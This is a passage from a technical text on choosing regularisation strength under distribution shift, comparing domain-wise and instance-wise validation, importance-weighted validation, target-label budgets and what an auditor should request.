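Low accuracy before fine-tuning does not by itself mean that the anchor is wrong. On questions in Faroese, the original model also scored 0%, yet the penalised model reached 45%, compared with 42% for ordinary fine-tuning, and repeated runs confirmed a benefit. The answers were phrases from the accompanying passage, so the original model probably gave the right words a reasonable probability. It is therefore worth checking, before fine-tuning, what probability the original model gives the correct answers, as well as how often it produces them. In a reinforcement learning test on school mathematics,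 accuracy was 88% with the penalty and 91% without it, but this difference is too small to trust on 100 problems.

In a linear model, a positive pretrained coefficient is a better anchor than zero only if the true coefficient in the new domain is more than half as large. Suppose the agency's old model gives nearness to the station a coefficient of 1, but tenants now work from home and the true coefficient is only 0.3. Keeping the old value gives a squared error of 0.49, while setting it to zero gives 0.09.

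Held-out flats from the new sample reveal this mistake only if their distances to the station vary. If they are all equally far away, every value of λ gives the same validation error for that coefficient, and the anchor alone determines the model's prediction for a flat in another street. The agency then needs rents from flats at different distances to tell whether to keep, shrink or drop the old coefficient.

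## Choosing the strength with held-out domains or target data

How to choose λ for a shifted distribution depends on what data is available besides one training set. The practitioner may have labelled data from several sources, unlabelled inputs from the target distribution Q, or a few labels from Q.

### Leaving out whole domains

With several training domains, there are two ways to validate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe both. Instance-wise validation sets aside some examples from every domain and pools them. Domain-wise validation leaves out whole domains:

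1. Choose a grid of λ values for the averaged loss, so that a value means the same when a domain drops out.
2. Leave out one domain. Scale the features using the remaining domains only, fit the model at every λ, and record each error on the domain left out.
3. Repeat this for every domain.
4. For each λ, average the errors, giving every domain equal weight regardless of its size.
5. Refit on all the domains at the λ with the lowest average.

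A short calculation shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose the effect of floor area on rent varies between districts, with mean β and variance τ². The agency has m flats from each of K districts, floor area has variance 1 in all of them, and the label noise has variance σ². The best λ for new flats in the same districts and the best λ for a new district are

$$\lambda_{\text{same}}=\frac{\sigma^2/(mK)}{\beta^2+\tau^2/K},\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}=\frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}{K\beta^2}.$$

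As the number of flats per district grows, $\lambda_{\text{same}}$ falls towards zero, but $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ stays at or above τ²/(Kβ²), because even a thousand flats from one district provide information about only that district's effect. With four districts of 1,000 flats, β = τ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, $\lambda_{\text{same}}$ is 0.0008 and $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ is 0.25.

The second λ is more than 300 times the first, but using it lowers the expected squared error in a new district only from 0.313 to 0.300 (excluding label noise). In both cases, 0.25 of the error comes from the new district's own deviation from the average, which no λ can remove.

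Domain-wise validation also tends to select too large a λ, because each fit uses only K − 1 of the K domains. In this model, the best λ for K − 1 domains is K/(K − 1) times the best λ for the final fit, which uses all K. That makes it a third too large with four domains and double the best value with two.

### A bound with an extra complexity term

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, reach a similar conclusion for general models ("DG" stands for domain generalisation). They assume that the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one distribution over domains. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the model's output, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model in the class satisfies

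$$L_{\text{new}}\le \hat L_{\text{train}}+2\mathcal R_{Km}+2\mathcal R_{K}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Km}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on a new domain, and $\hat L_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss. $\mathcal R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can match N random plus and minus signs. For linear models whose coefficient vector has a maximum length, $\mathcal R_N$ is typically proportional to that maximum divided by √N.

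The proof first bounds the error from seeing only m examples of each training domain, which gives $\mathcal R_{Km}$, and then the error from seeing only K domains, which gives $\mathcal R_K$. A bound for new examples from the training domains uses only the first step. With 1,000 examples per domain, $\mathcal R_K$ is about 32 times $\mathcal R_{Km}$, so the bound for new domains grows much faster with the length of the coefficient vector, and a larger λ minimises it.

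This does not prove that the λ with the lowest risk is larger, because the gap between the bound and the risk can change with λ, so the two can be minimised at different values of λ. The gap is also wide here. With three training domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only with 17 or more domains.

The best λ also depends on how the target domain arises. If an agency expands into a district because rents there respond more strongly to floor area, the district is not a random draw, and the agency may need a smaller λ than instance-wise validation selects.

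Li and colleagues also convert an average-case bound A into a bound for a single new domain, A + √(9A), which holds for 90% of domains. An average-case bound of 0.05 becomes 0.72. Since this expression rises with A, the same λ minimises both bounds. The domain where the model does worst may still need a different λ, because this result is only about the bounds.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) bounds the number of training domains a learner needs and analyses a method that minimises the highest error over those domains. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a polylogarithmic factor. The number depends on a property of the model class called the domain shattering dimension, so the result is more useful for planning data collection than for setting λ.

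### Linear classifiers on six benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested their prediction on six image benchmarks with four to ten domains each. In PACS, for example, the domains are art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and in Terra Incognita they are four camera-trap locations. For most tests, they extracted features with a frozen pretrained network and trained a linear support vector machine on them. They minimised C times the average loss plus the squared length of the coefficient vector, so λ = 1/C. They varied log₂ C from −10 to 10, which takes λ from 1,024 down to about 0.001, and averaged the results over five random splits.

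On every benchmark, the λ with the highest accuracy on left-out domains was larger than the λ with the highest accuracy on new images from the training domains. Those sweeps used the test labels, but in a second experiment Li and colleagues chose λ without them, using domain-wise or instance-wise validation on the remaining domains. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the test domain and the geometric mean of the selected λ values. Rotated MNIST uses raw pixels, and the other rows use features from ViT-B8, the larger of two networks.

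| Benchmark | Accuracy, domain-wise | Accuracy, instance-wise | λ, domain-wise | λ, instance-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 71.6 | 71.2 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| PACS | 74.3 | 70.6 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| VLCS | 80.4 | 80.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| OfficeHome | 73.6 | 73.1 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| SVIRO | 97.2 | 95.3 | 0.81 | 0.008 |
| Terra Incognita | 45.4 | 38.8 | 1.2 | 0.005 |

Domain-wise validation selected the larger average λ in every row and in all five comparisons that used the smaller network, ViT-S8. Across both networks, its accuracy was higher in eight of eleven comparisons and at most 0.2 points lower in the other three. The accuracy gap is largest on Terra Incognita, where the two values of λ differ most, and negligible on VLCS, where they are almost equal.

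Results vary widely between the domains behind each average. On Terra Incognita, domain-wise validation gained 6.6, 15.0 and 7.5 points at three locations and lost 2.8 at the fourth. The mean gain of 6.6 points is the largest in the table, but with only four locations its standard error is about 3.7, so it could be due to chance. On PACS with the smaller network, domain-wise validation scored lower on paintings, cartoons and sketches, and its higher average came entirely from a nine-point gain on photographs.

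Domain-wise validation did not select a larger λ than instance-wise validation for every test domain. When Caltech images were the VLCS test domain and the features came from ViT-B8, it selected λ = 2, while instance-wise validation selected 4. The sweeps are good evidence that a larger λ is usually better for a new domain when the features are frozen, but they do not support multiplying every in-distribution λ by a fixed factor.

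### The opposite result for fine-tuned networks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that instance-wise validation did better. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine training methods on seven image benchmarks. For each method and test domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, trained a network with each, and applied several selection rules to the results. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

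Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the test domains with instance-wise validation and 63.8% with domain-wise validation. Selecting settings on labelled data from the test domain gave 68.9%, so neither validation method selected the best settings available.

Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from Colored MNIST, a two-class task in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. Accuracy there was 52.0% with instance-wise validation and 34.2%, well below chance, with domain-wise validation. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for domain-wise validation leaves a single domain for training. The model then cannot learn that the colour link is unstable, which may explain the low accuracy. Without Colored MNIST, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points.

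Li and colleagues reply that 20 settings and three repetitions are too few to tune a deep network accurately. They argue that their own result is decisive because a linear support vector machine has one hyperparameter and a training problem with no bad local minima. They also trained small networks with eight of the DomainBed methods and found that accuracy on new domains depended on the complexity of the trained network, much as it had depended on C in the linear sweeps.

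The reply is plausible but incomplete. Li and colleagues did not repeat the DomainBed experiment with a denser search, and they left out Colored MNIST. On PACS, instance-wise validation beat domain-wise validation by 2.4 points for fine-tuned networks, about three standard errors, so noise probably doesn't explain that gap. Fine-tuning also changes the features, while the linear experiments kept them fixed. For a linear model on frozen features, domain-wise validation is the better default with at least four or five domains. For a fine-tuned network, the evidence does not clearly favour either rule, so it is worth running both and testing the two selected models on any labelled data from Q.

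A small drop in accuracy between training domains and new ones is a poor reason to choose a λ, because a penalty strong enough to make every prediction the same can remove the drop completely. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that specialised domain-generalisation methods had a smaller drop than ordinary training on most problems, but lower accuracy on the new domains.

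### Weighting the validation errors

Suppose the agency has only one training district, but can see the features of flats in the new district and not their rents. If the shift is a pure covariate shift, it can estimate the error there by reweighting the validation examples from the old district. Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of the inputs on P and Q. Then

$$R_Q(f)=\int q(x)\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb E[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb E_P\!\left[w(x)\,\ell\right],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} .$$

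This identity requires the expected loss at each input to be the same on P and Q, and p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller built a validation method on it in 2007. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes the method as ordinary cross-validation, except that it multiplies the loss on each held-out example by w(x) before averaging.

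Suppose 90% of the flats in the old district are on lower floors and 10% on upper floors, while the new district has equal numbers of each.

| Flats | Share on P | Share on Q | Weight | Error at λ = 0.01 | Error at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower floors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Upper floors | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary average | | | | 0.14 | 0.156 |
| Weighted average | | | | 0.30 | 0.22 |

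Ordinary validation selects λ = 0.01, while weighted validation correctly selects λ = 1. But only ten of the 100 validation flats are on upper floors, and they account for half the total weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is 36, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 36 flats.

The loss of precision can be far worse. For one Gaussian feature with variance 1 on P and variance v on Q, the effective sample size is $\sqrt{v(2-v)}$ times the actual one. At v = 1.5 this factor is about 0.87, but with 20 independent features it is raised to the power of 20, which reduces 1,000 validation examples to about 56. At v = 2 or more, the weights have infinite variance even for a single feature.

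*Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2017) notes that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any loss but may have high variance. An unbiased error estimate can still lead to a poor choice of λ, because the examples that matter most on Q may be too rare on P to appear in the validation set.

Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, used a simulation with one feature and two classes to measure how covariate shift harms the choice of λ. They drew 100 training examples, widened the target distribution, and compared the λ that each validation method selected with the λ that was best on labelled target data. The values are averages over 100 repetitions and use the summed-loss convention.

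| Target variance within each class | Ordinary validation | Weighted, exact weights | Weighted, nearest-neighbour weights | Best on target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 33 | 102 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 53 | 207 |
| 4 | 4 | 77 | 64 | 296 |

Ordinary validation did not adjust λ for the shift at all. Weighting moved λ in the right direction, but at a variance of 4 even the exact weights gave a λ only about a quarter of the best value. The standard errors are large, and at a variance of 2 the gap between the λ from the exact weights and the best value is only about one standard error. At a variance of 4 it is more than three.

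Weights estimated from data sometimes did much worse. Kernel mean matching, a popular method that chooses weights to make the training inputs resemble the target inputs, gave −14 at a variance of 4, so it moved λ the wrong way. The nearest-neighbour method, which counts how many target inputs have each training input as their nearest neighbour, came closest to the exact weights.

The larger λ compensates for a straight line's poor fit to a curved relation. In this simulation the average label levels off at −1 and 1 for extreme inputs, so a wide target distribution needs a shallower line. A training sample of 100 contains few of the extreme inputs that reveal this.

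### Reducing the noise in the weights

Weights average 1 on P, so a validation sample whose weights average more than 1 contains too many heavily weighted examples. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) corrects for this by regressing the weighted losses on the weights and subtracting from the estimate the slope times the amount by which the average weight exceeds 1.

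Suppose the agency's validation sample contains 14 upper-floor flats instead of ten. The average weight is then 1.18, and the weighted error at λ = 0.01 is 0.40 instead of 0.30. The slope is 0.55, and subtracting 0.55 × 0.18 brings the estimate back to 0.30. The correction is exact here only because every flat of the same type has the same error. It cannot help if the sample contains no upper-floor flats.

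Practitioners rarely know p and q, so they commonly estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart, then multiplying its odds for Q by the ratio of the two sample sizes. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* does this with logistic regression, and notes that the classifier's own regularisation strongly affects the weights. A very strong penalty makes the weights nearly equal, so weighted validation becomes nearly the same as ordinary validation. The λ selected for the main model therefore depends on the classifier's λ, and the sweep should include several values of the classifier's λ.

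It makes sense to calculate the effective sample size before looking at the weighted errors. If it is below about 100, or if removing the five most heavily weighted examples changes the selected λ, the weighted curve is too noisy to use in place of ordinary validation. Weighting is unnecessary where the in-distribution ranking of λ values already holds on the target distribution, or where the signal has no preferred direction.

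### What unlabelled inputs can and cannot reveal

Under covariate shift, unlabelled inputs from Q, combined with the fitted coefficients, suggest whether to raise or lower λ. You can also use these inputs to check whether any fall outside the training range, but not to detect a regression shift.

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use unlabelled inputs for a related problem. A team has a model trained on P, trains a replacement on shifted data, and wants to know whether the replacement will do worse on P. Their bound on the change in risk on P is the sum of four terms:

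- the gap between training error and true error for the old model;
- the same gap for the new model;
- the difference between the two models' training errors;
- the change in the new model's risk between P and the shifted distribution.

They bound the last term by the new model's sensitivity to its inputs times the distance between the two input distributions. To estimate sensitivity, they measure how steeply the loss changes around each example and take the 99th percentile. They separate the difference in training errors into an effect of the data and an effect of the model, and bound the model's effect by the average distance between the two models' outputs on the shifted inputs.

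The practical score adds that output distance to the estimate of the last term. In a test on 20 candidate networks, fine-tuned on sketches to replace a network trained on real images, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm on real images and separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly at the chosen threshold. A standard confidence score did almost as well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in absolute value and a separation score of 0.98 out of 1, which is a slight difference with 20 candidates.

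The coefficient formula in Anjidani and colleagues' ridge regression example contradicts their argument that the bound and the true change in risk both grow in proportion to the shift in the input mean. With one feature, a true coefficient of 1 and λ = 1, shifting the mean by 0.1 changes the risk on P by −0.0025, and shifting it by 0.2 changes it by −0.0097. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the change in risk but only doubles the bound. The replacement model is better on P in this example because the shifted inputs are further from zero, so the same penalty shrinks the coefficient less.

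TRACE does not estimate risk on Q, so it cannot select λ for Q. But the output-distance argument applies to any two models, including the same model trained at two regularisation strengths. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of the inputs from Q, their accuracies on Q differ by at most one percentage point, regardless of the labels or how the relation between inputs and labels has changed. A practitioner can therefore run the candidate models on unlabelled inputs from Q before paying for labels. If the models rarely disagree, the choice between them makes little difference to accuracy on Q.

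### How many target labels are enough

When the candidates do disagree, a few labels from Q can settle the choice. Suppose exactly one of two classifiers is right on a fraction D of the inputs, and their accuracies differ by Δ. To detect the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labelled examples should be about

$$N\approx 7.85\,\frac{D-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

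If D is 10% and Δ is three percentage points, this gives about 860 labelled examples. Testing the two models on separate samples would take around 2,800 for each model if both are about 80% accurate.

With two classes, most of the 860 labels are unnecessary. When the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the label does not affect the comparison. The practitioner can draw 860 inputs from Q at random, run both models, and label only the roughly 86 where they disagree. If the difference is as assumed, the better model will be right on about 56 of them and the other on about 30.

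Detecting a larger difference in accuracy takes far fewer labels. If the models disagree on 20% of the inputs and differ in accuracy by ten points, about 150 inputs and 30 labels are enough. Scarce labels are therefore best used to compare two or three candidates that are far apart on the grid, such as the instance-wise choice, the domain-wise choice and any second local minimum.

Using the same labels to choose λ and to report the error understates the error. Suppose models trained with eight different strengths are equally accurate on Q, and for any two of them, exactly one is right on 10% of the inputs. With 200 labels, the model that scores highest will on average appear about two percentage points more accurate than it is.

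When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on labelled test-domain data, they limited each training method to 20 queries and did not allow early stopping on those labels. They also mention a more elaborate safeguard, taken from differential privacy, that adds random noise to each reported accuracy so that repeated queries reveal less about the particular sample. They do not consider selection on the test domain a valid way to compare methods for unseen domains. A practitioner who has labels from Q can legitimately use them for selection, as long as the reported error is measured on other examples.

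Such labels can also go into the training set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. Training on some of these labels changes the training distribution, so the λ sweep needs repeating.

### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor judging whether someone set λ well needs the records of the whole sweep, because the selected value alone reveals very little.

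| Record | What to check |
|---|---|
| The λ grid | The values cover several orders of magnitude. The team states whether the loss is a sum or an average, how it scaled the features and, for networks, the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. |
| Both error curves | The team recorded error on in-distribution data and on shifted data at every λ, with a separate curve for each domain or group. An average can hide a domain where the selected λ does harm. |
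| Seeds | Each λ has several runs, and the team compared strengths seed by seed. The difference that decided the choice is larger than the variation between runs. |
| Selection rule | The team fixed the rule before seeing the results. The records show which data it used, how many settings the team tried, and whether any labels from Q influenced the choice. |
| Metric | The selection metric is the error that matters in use. If the team used log loss to choose a model that only assigns classes, misclassification error should lead to a similar λ. |
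| Position of the optimum | The selected λ is inside the grid. If it is at an edge, the team extended the grid and repeated the sweep. |

Edge values are easy to miss in published results too. In Li and colleagues' sweeps on Rotated MNIST, instance-wise validation selected C = 1,024, the largest value on the grid, for five of the six test domains. The optimum may be an even weaker penalty, in which case the average λ in the table understates the difference between the two rules.

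If the team has not kept its curves, the auditor can ask it to refit the model at the selected λ, at a tenth of that value and at ten times that value, then compare the three fits on the same labelled sample from Q. If either alternative clearly beats the selected λ, the team should repeat the sweep before deployment.
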